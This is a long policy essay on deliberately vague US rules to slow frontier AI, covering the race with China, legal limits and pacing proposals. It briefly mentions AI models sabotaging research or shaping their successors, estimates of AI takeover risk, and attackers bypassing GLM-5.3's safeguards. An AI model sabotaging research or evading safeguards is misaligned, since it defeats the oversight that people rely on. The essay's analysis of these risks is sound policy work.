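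The true gap may be larger than the published figures. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, put open models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. A likely reason is that developers can train on public tests, deliberately or by accident. All these comparisons also leave out models that companies have built but not released.

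### What happens to China if America slows down

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research group that favors pacing, estimated in *How to pace the US frontier* that the United States was about four to eight months ahead of China. But it thought China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely.

If American companies stopped developing new models, China would take longer to catch up than the time it is now behind, because its developers get much of their progress from the United States. They train their own models on the answers of better American ones, which is called distillation, and they use methods that American researchers discovered. After a stop, they would run out of new American models and methods to copy.

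To estimate roughly how much this matters, suppose America's lead over China is six months and normally stays there because both countries advance at the same speed. If China would need twelve months to make those six months of progress on its own, it would be moving at half its usual speed. Suppose also that a smaller American slowdown would slow China in proportion.

| What American companies do over a year | Lead afterward, if China gets half its speed from them | Lead afterward, if China doesn't depend on them |
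|---|---|---|
| Develop 20 percent more slowly | 4.8 months | 3.6 months |
| Stop for three months, then resume | 4.5 months | 3 months |
| Develop at half speed | 3 months | None |
| Stop for the whole year | None | China leads by 6 months |

On these assumptions, if every American company had stopped all development for the 18 days that Fable 5 was off the market, the country's lead would have shrunk by about nine days. The country could tolerate a modest slowdown but not a long one. The AI Futures Project itself thinks that the United States can gain "at most a year or so" by slowing down alone, and that anything longer requires an agreement with China.

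Its plan also assumes that the United States can speed up again if China is about to take the lead. Officials can repeal a published limit in a day, but ending deliberate uncertainty is harder because they have to convince companies that they will no longer be unpredictable. American developers moved ahead quickly once the government backed down in the summer of 2026, but the government had frightened them for only a few weeks.

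Theft could also limit the American lead. The AI Futures Project says that American companies are far from able to keep out a foreign government's spies, so China could get a powerful model soon after an American company builds it. It suggests that the United States might gain a larger lead over China if companies slowed down and used the time to improve their security. A vague legal threat doesn't require companies to use the time that way.

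Legal uncertainty that applied only to releasing models would affect the American lead differently. American developers would keep training new models and using them internally, while Chinese developers would have fewer American models to distill. Published rankings would then show China catching up even if the actual American lead was growing.

### What holds Chinese developers back

Chinese companies would have difficulty taking advantage of an American pause. The United States received 72 percent of the AI computing power installed worldwide since 2022, and China received about 10 percent, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because it had run out of capacity. Publishing the model's weights solves part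 of this problem by letting other companies run the model on their own chips, but Moonshot still needs chips to train its next model.

China also has its own rules. Developers must pass a security assessment and register a model before offering it to the public, and more than 700 models had done so by the end of 2025. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), two American policy analysts, cite this in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* as evidence that a country can review models and still have a fast-moving industry. One early review delayed Baidu's chatbot ERNIE Bot by about six months, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025). However, these rules apply only to public services, so a Chinese company can train a model without waiting for approval.

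Graylin and Rosenwasser also point out that Beijing discouraged its developers from buying Nvidia's H200 chips, although they were better than any domestic alternative. They take this to mean that China does not put reaching AGI quickly above all its other goals. It could also mean that China expects a long race and wants its own chip industry before the race ends. In either case, China has chosen for now to go more slowly than it could, and it might choose differently if it saw a chance to overtake the United States.

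### Foreign customers

After the June order, customers outside the United States had to choose between American models that they could lose at any time and slightly worse open models, most of them Chinese. Michael Froman, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations, described the choice this way and thought many countries might prefer independence even if it meant using somewhat worse models.

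Suppliers saw the order as an opportunity. The day after it was issued, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a license that lets any company download the model and run it on its own hardware. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. The Japanese company Sakana advertised Fugu Ultra as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls." Graylin and Rosenwasser say none of this was a coincidence.

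A language model takes more than a day to build, though, so the order can have affected only the timing and the advertising. Graylin and Rosenwasser also mention that Singapore's national model and the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think build on Qwen, but those projects date from 2025, before the United States had restricted any AI model. The order seems to have given foreign governments another reason to do what they were already doing.

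Graylin and Rosenwasser's most striking figure comes from OpenRouter, a service through which developers send requests to many different models. Chinese open-weight models rose from less than 2 percent of its traffic in late 2024 to about 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026. Graylin and Rosenwasser published this on July 1, less than three weeks after the order, so nearly all of this growth must also have come before it. OpenRouter also makes it unusually easy to switch models, and its figures don't include large companies that buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI.

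Price is a simpler explanation for much of the growth. On cybersecurity tasks that both models always solved, AISI calculated that Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In a similar comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, cost $0.28.

Still, the fear of losing access is reasonable, and open-weight models address it because neither the developer nor any government can change or take back a model once a customer has downloaded it. An American company can offer a lower price or a better product, but it can't guarantee that its government won't restrict access.

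### Researchers

American AI companies depend heavily on people from other countries. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that more than two thirds of the top AI researchers working in the United States trained abroad, and that up to 70 percent of the technical staff at leading developers are foreign-born. Abiri cites research showing that 47 percent of top AI researchers studied in China as undergraduates, so China could gain some of the people that the United States lost.

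The 70 percent figure overstates how many people a rule like the June order would exclude, because the order applied to foreign nationals and many foreign-born researchers have become American citizens.

There is no good evidence that researchers left because of such a brief order. Most would have a strong reason to stay, since the United States has about seven times as much new computing power as China. Doubt about whether their employer could sell a model would probably not drive them away, but doubt about whether they could use it themselves is more serious. A foreign researcher deciding whether to move a family to San Francisco for several years might reasonably turn down the job if a letter on a Friday evening could lock foreign staff out of the company's best model.

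### Influence over safety

US officials can pressure Anthropic or OpenAI, but they have no control over a Chinese model that people have already downloaded. If customers switch to such models, American safety policy will cover less of the AI that the world uses.

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is an example of what this could mean. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that attackers could use simple techniques to get around its safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. None of these techniques worked on Anthropic's protected models. These researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. But Bogaart and colleagues reported that Epoch AI also got GLM-5.3 to build working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

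Z.ai delayed publishing the weights for safety reasons and added several layers of protection. A researcher at Concordia AI, a consultancy in Beijing, believed this was the first time a Chinese developer had publicly cited safety as the reason for a delay, according to ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Z.ai may have had in mind Anthropic's decision four months earlier to restrict its first Mythos model.

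If so, the United States has some influence over safety that doesn't depend on its market share. The AI Futures Project hopes that China might follow American limits because China also wants AI development to go safely. But Chinese officials can't copy limits that are deliberately left unclear, and they might see the uncertainty as one more attempt to control who gets the best models.

### Does caution lose the race?

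Some people think any friction helps China win. Google told the US government in 2025 that regulation brings "costs and delays" that let adversaries gain ground, and OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030" (both quoted by Abiri). The investor Marc Andreessen wants the United States to win so that "our way of life is not displaced by the much darker Chinese vision." Panickssery quotes this in *China Derangement Syndrome* and replies that China is not going to invade and topple the United States.

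The companies' argument is stronger than it sounds if AI will soon do most AI research, although they have an obvious interest in avoiding regulation. A country with a three-month lead at that point could use its better models to extend that small lead, perhaps decisively. The employees who signed the July letter fear the same acceleration in AI research.

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls the opposing policy, giving up safety rules to win the race, the "Regulation Sacrifice." A government that adopts it assumes that a lead will last, that rules slow companies down a lot, and that arriving first adds more security than careless development takes away. He rejects all three assumptions. His main evidence against a lasting lead is that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from 9.26 percent in January 2024 to 1.70 percent in February 2025.

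This evidence is rather old, and it proves less than Abiri thinks. Almost two years later, Chinese models were still about three months behind. They catch up with each American model, but only after a better one has come out. Abiri's point that leads are short can also support the other side, because a country that is only a few months ahead could lose its lead during a long delay.

Abiri does not support deliberate uncertainty. He argues that clear rules help companies and that "uncertain liability creates paralysis." A supporter of the proposal would agree that uncertainty causes paralysis but would consider this the intended effect.

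Scott Alexander made a more quantitative case in late 2025 in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He considered the safety laws that legislators were then discussing, which would mostly have required companies to test their models and disclose their safety plans. Alexander guessed that the tests might cost OpenAI $25 million, while training GPT-6 would probably cost $25 billion to $75 billion. People at AI companies told him that delay and complexity would bring the total closer to 1 percent of the cost of training. He added another 1 percent for the next round of laws. If the United States could otherwise train a model ten times as large as China's best, it could still train one 9.8 times as large.

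Alexander equated a tenfold advantage in computing power with a lead of one to two years. At that rate, a 2 percent increase in costs would shorten the lead by three to six days. He thought selling advanced chips to China would do far more damage, because it could cut the American advantage to about twofold.

Commenters on Astral Codex Ten disputed his 1 percent figure. One wrote that outside audits and chips that report their location would cost much more than he allowed. Another pointed out that safety advocates often ask for a cap on the computing power used in training, which would cost more as the country built more data centers. A third argued that a country can sensibly adopt light rules alone, but that heavy ones, such as a halt to frontier development, make little sense without an international agreement.

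Deliberate uncertainty should be grouped with the heavy rules because its purpose is to make companies build less, so Alexander's figures can't be used to defend it. If it delayed the next generation of models by six months, the effect would be at least thirty times what he estimated for safety laws. His estimate that the US leads by one to two years also looks too high, since researchers measured gaps of three to seven months in 2026.

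Alexander's criticism of Colorado's 2024 law on AI discrimination is more relevant to the proposal. The law required schools, hospitals and businesses to assess their AI systems for a kind of discrimination that he thought it defined badly. He feared that it would put "a constant miasma of fear and bureaucracy" over small organizations, and that some would never adopt AI. He believes China expects to win by using AI more widely in factories, drones and public services, even if its models are slightly worse. If he is right, a vague law that frightens users of AI could harm American competitiveness more than one that slows developers, and it would do less for safety.

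### Clear and unclear rules that cause the same delay

Any rule that delays American models by three months gives Chinese developers three months. Customers, however, care about how the delay comes about.

Suppose a bank in Brazil is choosing an AI model for its customer service system. Building the system costs $10 million with either model. The system would be worth $16 million to the bank with an American model and $13 million with a Chinese open-weight model. The bank will choose the American model, for a profit of $6 million instead of $3 million. If a published rule delays the American model by three months, the American system might be worth $15 million. The bank will still wait for it and make $5 million.

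Now suppose that there is no rule, but a 25 percent chance that officials will cut off the model for a year soon after the bank has built its system. The average delay is again three months. But the bank can't leave its customers without service for a year, so if officials cut off the model it will have to spend another $10 million to rebuild the system with the Chinese one, and will lose $7 million overall. Its expected profit from the American model is then

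0.75 × $6 million − 0.25 × $7 million = $2.75 million

This is less than the $3 million it can make from the Chinese model, so the bank chooses the Chinese model from the start. Under the published rule, the bank would have remained a customer for the American model.

The bank could protect itself by designing a system that works with several models. If switching cost only $2 million, the bank would choose the American model as long as the chance of a cutoff was below 60 percent. Many companies can build such systems, which may be one reason the June order had no dramatic effect on sales. But the same flexibility also makes it easier for customers to leave an American model for a cheaper one.

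Investors in data centers face a similar problem. They can add a known delay to their schedules, but they can't plan around a ban that may never come or may last for years. Froman complained that companies had "no certainty as to the nature of such interventions."

One possible advantage of uncertainty over a clear rule is that it would reveal less to China, though the United States would probably gain very little from this. If the United States announced that its companies would stop for six months, Chinese developers would know how long they had to catch up, and their government could decide whether an all-out effort was worthwhile. But even without that information, Chinese developers already have good reason to work as fast as their chips allow.

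Officials could reduce the damage by making clear that they would never withdraw a model already on sale. The Brazilian bank could then build its system without fear of losing the model, and only future models would be in doubt. The June order instead withdrew a model that customers had begun to use.

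## Whether the Constitution and administrative law allow it

Even if deliberate uncertainty could slow AI development without doing unacceptable harm, officials would need legal authority to create it, and companies could ask courts to stop them. Officials' existing powers were created for other purposes, and most affect sales much more than training.

### Powers that officials could use

| Power | What it reaches | Effect on development |
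|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Transfers of goods, software and technology to foreigners, including foreign nationals in the United States | Can keep foreign employees away from a model |
| Emergency economic powers | Transactions in which foreigners have an interest, once the president declares an emergency | Could block foreign money, but hardly touches a purely American project |
| Defense Production Act | Orders for goods and services the military needs, allocation of scarce supplies, and surveys of industry | Could make developers report training runs, or divert chips from them |
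| Procurement exclusions | Sales to federal agencies and their contractors | None directly |

Export control is the most useful of these. In January 2025 the Biden administration added the weights of the most advanced closed models to the list of controlled technology, but the Trump administration announced in May that it would rescind the rule. The June 2026 order against Anthropic was the first time the government enforced export controls to limit access to an AI model, as Rozenshtein noted in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Export controls don't forbid training, and they slow research mainly by denying foreign employees access to a model, as the June order briefly did.

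The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president block dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency. The act exempts "informational materials." In 2020, federal judges in Washington and Pennsylvania relied partly on that exemption when they blocked restrictions on the video app TikTok. A company whose model mainly produces text could make the same argument.

The Defense Production Act comes closest to covering AI development. President Biden used it in 2023 to make developers report training runs of more than 10^26 operations, a requirement President Trump revoked in January 2025. Officials could also try to use it to take chips away from a training run, if they could show that national defense required it. But Congress meant the act to get the military more of what it needs. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use it to make Anthropic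 supply its Claude models without restrictions, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

Procurement exclusions let an agency refuse to buy from a supplier that might endanger its computer systems. An excluded developer can lose a lot of money, but it can still train models and sell them to everyone else.

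### Punishing a company for a rule it could not have known

In *FCC v. Fox* (2012), the Supreme Court threw out the Federal Communications Commission's penalties against broadcasters because the agency had not given them fair notice. For years the agency had generally tolerated a single swear word on television. In 2004 it adopted a stricter policy and applied it to broadcasts from 2002 and 2003. It also fined ABC and its affiliates about $1.24 million for roughly seven seconds of nudity. The Court explained that people need to know what the law requires so that they can obey it, and that officials need precise rules so that they don't enforce the law arbitrarily or against people they dislike.

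Courts tolerate more vagueness in rules that regulate business than in rules that regulate speech. In a 1982 case about a shop that sold drug paraphernalia, the Supreme Court reasoned that a business can study the law before it acts and can ask officials what an unclear rule means. This reasoning helps a government much less if its rules are vague on purpose than if they are vague by accident, because officials who wanted companies to stay uncertain would have to refuse to answer the companies' questions.

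A court would probably reject a large fine on a developer for training a model too soon if nobody had told the developer how long to wait. But the fair notice requirement gives a company little protection when officials refuse permission for something it has not yet done. The June letter told Anthropic to stop giving foreigners access to its models, and Anthropic risked a penalty only if it disobeyed. The Constitution therefore does less to restrain the threat that worries developers most, that the government will not let them sell a model they have already paid for.

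### Threats against speech

An official's informal pressure can violate the First Amendment even if the official cannot punish anyone. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of publications it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission could not ban a book, but it mentioned in its letters that it could recommend prosecution, and police officers visited the distributors afterward. The Supreme Court held that this was censorship.

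In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court applied the same principle to pressure on a company's business partners. The National Rifle Association accused Maria Vullo, New York's chief insurance regulator, of offering to overlook insurers' unrelated violations if they stopped working with gun groups. The Court ruled unanimously that the alleged conduct would be unconstitutional. An official may criticize a company and urge others to avoid it, but may not use regulatory power to punish its speech. This limit also applies to the agency threats Tim Wu defends, although most of the threats he had in mind concern business conduct rather than speech.

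It is unclear how much of an AI company's work counts as speech. A chief executive's essay on AI safety clearly does. In May 2025, in a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida said she was not yet prepared to treat a chatbot's output as speech. Training a model is even harder to describe as speech, because the public has not yet seen any of the model's output.

The encryption disputes of the 1990s are the closest comparison. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program, and the government told him he needed an export license. A Ninth Circuit panel ruled for him in 1999. It treated the license requirement as a prior restraint, an order that stops speech before anyone hears it, which courts almost never allow. The panel objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion and no firm deadline, and that applicants had no right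 to go to court.

A secret standard for releasing AI models would have some of the same faults. But the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its rules. The panel had also limited its decision to source code, which programmers read and discuss. Nobody can read an argument in the billions of numbers in a model's weights. A developer that published its weights for researchers would have a respectable First Amendment claim, but a developer that sold access to a closed model would have a weaker claim.

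### Arbitrary decisions, and a large exception

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) lets judges cancel an agency's decision if it is arbitrary. A decision is arbitrary if, for example, the agency relied on something Congress did not want it to consider, or gave an explanation that contradicts its own evidence. Even an agency with broad discretion must give good reasons. In 2016 a federal judge overturned the Financial Stability Oversight Council's decision to designate the insurer MetLife as a danger to the financial system, because the council had departed from its own guidance and refused to consider what the designation would cost the company.

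However, a company can usually sue under the APA only over a final decision, and a worrying speech or an unanswered letter isn't a final decision. Judges also seldom order an agency to write a rule. When Coinbase challenged the Securities and Exchange Commission's refusal to write the rules it had asked for, the court ordered the agency to explain its refusal better but did not order it to write the rules. Courts are therefore unlikely to stop a government that merely leaves the law unclear.

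Most of this review does not apply to export controls, even when the agency does make a decision. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts the Commerce Department's actions from the APA's requirements for public comment and its provisions on court review. A company can still claim that the department violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded its powers. The second kind of claim rarely succeeds, and the Supreme Court compared it to a "Hail Mary pass" in a 2025 case about nuclear waste. Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company that Commerce accused of using forced labor, made such a claim and lost in the D.C. Circuit in 2022.

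Judges thus give the least supervision to the power best suited to frightening AI developers. But the law still limits what counts as an export, and the June order was most vulnerable on that point.

### Was the June order lawful?

The government did not publish the order or explain its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says Commerce most likely sent an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a license for a particular activity. Commerce has often sent such letters to companies that sell chip technology to China. They take effect immediately and stay private. But they usually concern particular foreign buyers, and this order covered every foreign national.

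According to Just Security, the power behind these letters covers activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction. If Commerce relied on that power alone, it would have had to connect such weapons with a model that repairs faulty code, and that connection seems weak. Commerce's regulations also allow "is informed" letters for some other purposes, including certain military uses, so officials may have had a better argument that they did not disclose.

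Whether Anthropic was exporting anything depends on what the order controlled, and Rozenshtein considers several possibilities. The weights fit export law best, because they are technology that someone could copy and carry abroad. But they stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses Fable, so controlling them would have affected some of Anthropic's employees but almost none of its users.

Commerce could instead have treated certain answers as controlled technology. If Fable gives a foreign user instructions for building a cyberattack tool, the answer may contain information that the regulations cover. That would justify blocking such answers, but it would justify blocking all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters could not reliably separate the dangerous answers from the rest. The company and the government disagreed about whether the filters could do this.

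The broadest reading, that any foreign use of the model is an export, is legally the weakest because export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of software that runs on American servers. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend the controls to remote access. The House evidently thought existing law did not go far enough, though a court could disagree. Rozenshtein called the government's legal framework "facially plausible," and a narrower order might have survived.

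Anthropic could also have challenged the procedure. Judges decide how much of a hearing officials must give by weighing the company's interest, the risk of a mistake and the government's need to act fast. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), President Obama had ordered a Chinese-owned company to sell its wind farms near a Navy site. The D.C. Circuit held that the government should have shown the company the unclassified evidence and let it respond, even though the case involved national security.

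By that standard, the June letter looks inadequate, since Anthropic said it gave no details of the security concern. The risk of a mistake was also high. Anthropic later found that eight other models could reproduce the one working exploit in the Amazon report, and a short hearing might have revealed this. But David Sacks said officials had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw Fable. If so, the company had a warning and some chance to respond, and a court might have accepted a fuller hearing afterward.

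No judge ruled on these questions, because the government lifted the controls after 18 days. Courts normally dismiss a case once the government has withdrawn the action, but they make an exception when officials could easily repeat it. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court let a man continue his suit over the no-fly list even though the government had taken him off it. Anthropic could rely on that case, but a company that has its product back and has promised to cooperate has little reason to sue. The next developer to receive such a letter will face the same open questions, and officials can keep them open by settling each dispute before a judge rules.

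### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon has tested government pressure on an AI developer more thoroughly, though it concerned how the military could use Claude, not how fast Anthropic built new models. In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit every lawful use. The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

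On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a "supply chain risk," and so a danger to national security, or treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude. On February 27, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The government then issued formal designations under two different laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in separate courts.

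| Date in 2026 | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| March 26 | Federal district court in San Francisco | Blocked Trump's ban, Hegseth's announcement and the first designation while the case continued |
| April 8 | D.C. Circuit | Refused to suspend the second designation |
| August 27 | Federal district court in San Francisco | Ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims |
| September 25 | D.C. Circuit | Upheld the second designation by two votes to one |

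Judge Rita Lin, who heard the San Francisco case, wrote in March that if the military distrusted Claude, it "could just stop using Claude." She also wrote that the government's measures looked designed to punish Anthropic, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. Two weeks later, the D.C. Circuit declined to interfere with military purchasing during a war, contrasting such interference with the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company," according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. MeriTalk reported that, under the two rulings, Anthropic could work for other agencies but not the Pentagon, and defense contractors could use Claude for anything except Pentagon work.

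In August Lin held that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The Pentagon's only justification was a four-page memo that an official wrote after Trump's and Hegseth's announcements. The official warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot reach a model once the military has installed it, and the government did not dispute this. The official also complained in the memo that the company was acting "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press." The day after the Pentagon finalized the designation, the same official told Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

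Lin also found that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the government damaged its reputation and cut it off from federal work. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. The Associated Press' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported that the government was expected to fight the ruling.

A month later, the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite conclusion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic admits to building restrictions into Claude, that these had more than once stopped government users from completing tasks, and that a dispute over an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. In his view, the Pentagon had excluded the company because it refused a contract term, not because of its opinions on regulation.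 He also thought prompt notice and a chance to object afterward were enough. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over what counts as a supply chain risk.

The two courts applied different laws. The law in Lin's case concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, while the law in the Washington case covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person," which makes it easier to apply to an American company. Lin also reviewed much broader measures, including the ban on contractors' private dealings with Anthropic. But the judges also disagreed about why the government acted, and a higher court may have to decide who was right.

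Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticized the panel for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words described different threats. The court had not announced a decision by November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (2026) that it would probably agree to rehear the case. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that had favored the government.

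The September decision gives only limited support to the case for deliberate uncertainty. The government won by arguing that, as a customer, it needed a reliable product. A government that wanted fewer frontier models could not make that argument, because officials might oppose the development of a model even if it worked well for the military.

The pressure doesn't seem to have slowed Anthropic's development either. The company estimated that the full measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026, and more than a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns. Yet it announced Mythos Preview on April 7, while both cases were under way, and was soon talking with the White House about how the government might use the model.

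### Favoritism, secrecy and speed

Critics from different political traditions object to this way of governing AI. The libertarian Cato Institute and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, joined the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) supporting Anthropic. In *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory* (Noble and McSherry, 2026), the Electronic Frontier Foundation called the administration's approach to AI safety "haphazard at best" and at worst unconstitutional.

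Frazier (2026) makes the objection most systematically in *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, which Cato published the day after the June order. He argues that people should be able to learn the rules and adjust to them in advance, that officials should act only where they clearly have authority, and that the government should treat similar cases alike. He thinks the June order met none of these standards, because the public learned of it from Anthropic, nobody had expected it, its legal basis was doubtful, and other companies with similar models received no letter.

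An administration could repair some of these faults by choosing its targets more fairly, but deliberate uncertainty violates Frazier's first two principles by design. It also makes unequal treatment very hard to detect, because nobody can show that officials departed from a standard they never stated. When the June order came out, Hegseth, who was already fighting Anthropic in court, wrote of the company's expulsion from the Pentagon that "every passing day proves why that was the right move." Commerce may have had separate reasons, but without a published standard, neither Anthropic nor its competitors could tell.

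People who want AI slowed for the sake of safety ought to be troubled that vague legal threats are available to whoever holds office, not just to cautious officials dealing with reckless companies. In February the government used such threats against a company that refused to remove two safety restrictions. Other developers could reasonably conclude that it was safest to give officials what they wanted, whether or not that made their models less dangerous. In *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, Londono (2026) warned that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits and puts protected speech at risk.

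Defenders of official discretion reply that security decisions sometimes have to be secret and fast. If researchers find a way to turn a public model into a weapon, officials can't publish the method and invite comments for months while attackers use it. Congress accepted this in the law that the D.C. Circuit applied, which lets an agency act first when an urgent security interest requires it, as long as the agency gives notice and a chance to respond as soon as practicable. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* adds that a supplier able to withhold or alter an essential technology creates a risk even if it doesn't intend sabotage. The institute filed the only outside brief for the government in the D.C. Circuit.

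The reply is convincing about particular facts and emergencies. Officials can keep an attack method secret while still telling companies what kind of weakness would lead to a ban and how to get the ban lifted. Just Security similarly recommended that Commerce publish guidance on the nature of the threat, the steps needed to remove it, and the chance that other models would face similar restrictions. If officials need to move quickly, they can delay a hearing for days or weeks, but that need doesn't justify leaving companies uncertain indefinitely.

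Contractors already complain of too much uncertainty. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) objected that the September ruling widened what counts as a supply chain risk and left contractors less sure of their position. This uncertainty may do little to deter new AI models, because it mostly worries government contractors, and few of them build frontier models.

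### The problem with admitting the purpose

Unlike most regulators, officials who kept the law unclear to frighten companies could not tell a judge their purpose without giving those companies their best evidence. In a dispute over fair notice, the government normally argues that its rule was clear enough, and it could hardly argue that after announcing that it had made the rule unclear on purpose. Export law creates a similar problem because Congress declared in the 2018 act that the government should use export controls only as far as necessary for purposes such as limiting other countries' military strength. An official who admitted using them to slow American companies would strengthen the weak claim that Commerce had exceeded its powers.

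Lin's August ruling shows that trying to deter others can count against the government. Courts give officials more freedom when they act as a customer or employer. Lin refused the government that freedom, partly because it had tried to make an example of Anthropic. "A public example, by definition, operates by deterring third-party behavior," she wrote, and the intended audience was presumably other AI companies and defense contractors. Influencing a whole industry is what a regulator does, so she applied the stricter test for regulators. The proposal depends on deterring companies that the government hasn't yet acted against.

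Officials could give a false reason for their actions, but that is risky too. In 2019 the Supreme Court stopped the Commerce Department from adding a citizenship question to the census because the department's stated reason, enforcing voting rights law, was contrived. Judges would usually have less chance to examine the reasons for an export control, since the APA does not apply. But a company that made a constitutional claim could still use officials' emails and public posts as evidence, as Anthropic did. It is also hard to hide the aim from judges while making it obvious to company boards, because a hint clear enough to change a board's plans may also persuade a court.

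An agency could lawfully say that it is studying a rule for frontier models and will decide by a certain date, as long as that is true. Courts rarely interfere with an honest study, and companies may postpone a training run if they expect an answer soon. But if the agency kept moving the date to prolong the uncertainty, a judge might question whether the study was genuine.

Congress could solve part of the problem by explicitly authorizing an agency to slow frontier development. Officials could then admit that they wanted a slowdown without undermining their case. They would still have to give fair notice before punishing anyone and explain why companies should not know the rules.

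## Clear limits, licenses and liability as alternatives

If Congress gave an agency power to slow frontier development, the agency could publish a limit instead of leaving companies unsure what is legal. Customers and investors could plan around a published limit, but companies might evade it, and officials would need a way to check compliance.

### Limits on how developers use their computers

The AI Futures Project wrote its pacing proposals in about a week, after the July open letter, and calls them tentative. It describes four options and would start with the simplest.

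One clear limit would be a temporary pause on making frontier models more capable, including models that a company uses only internally. Officials could enforce it by requiring developers to use their chips only to answer outside customers' requests and to leave the rest idle, so they could not train anything. Developers could still find cheaper ways to run existing models, and a company that saw the pause coming might stockpile training data for later.

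The second option sets minimum shares of computing power for certain uses. A developer might have to use at least 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research that it publishes, which leaves 5 percent for developing more capable models. If a developer has $20 billion worth of computing power a year and now uses half of it for development, the rule would cut that from $10 billion to $1 billion. However, if its computing power doubled every year, the 5 percent would be worth $10 billion in a little over three years. The AI Futures Project therefore wants officials to test models regularly and adjust the shares if progress is too fast.

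Auditors with the same access as employees would check that the chips were really serving customers. A developer could still cheat by buying training data that an outside firm had produced with the developer's own models. So developers would have to agree not to buy AI-written data or train on customers' conversations.

Safety research is harder to check, because much of it also makes models more capable. The AI Futures Project proposes that companies publish it, so a company that used its safety share for ordinary research would pay the whole cost and give the results to its competitors. Auditors would let companies withhold some details, such as a model's design, since otherwise they might avoid running safety experiments on their best systems. The required share would start at about 5 percent, low enough to do little damage if companies wasted all of it, and rise once the arrangement worked.

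These shares would cost ordinary users of AI very little. Hospitals and banks might pay less, because developers would have more capacity to sell. The rule would be much harder on a new company with many chips and no product, because it could not train a model until it found customers.

Under the third option, companies could use AI in their own AI research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier. In early December 2026, Anthropic's researchers could have used Opus 4.6, released in February, but not Fable 5.2, released in November. The rule would have little effect while progress was slow but a large effect if AI began to improve itself quickly, because a nine-month-old model would then be far behind the newest one. It would also delay when a model could sabotage research or shape its successor to suit its own aims. Auditors would have to look at what the models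 were doing and decide whether it counted as AI research. The AI Futures Project would use either this rule or the minimum shares, but not both.

### A cap on risk

The fourth option is to limit the risk directly. Independent assessors would estimate the chance that a company's work would lead to an irreversible AI takeover, and the government would forbid the company to exceed a set level, for example 1 percent a month. Three companies at that level would together create about a 40 percent chance of takeover within 17 months. By comparison, American aviation regulators allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The AI Futures Project accepts such a high figure because, in its example, developing AI at full speed would bring a 75 percent chance of takeover.

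It considers a well-run risk cap the best of the four. A company could stay under the cap by using safer but less efficient methods or by withdrawing a model that misbehaved. It would not have to slow down when doing so would not improve safety.

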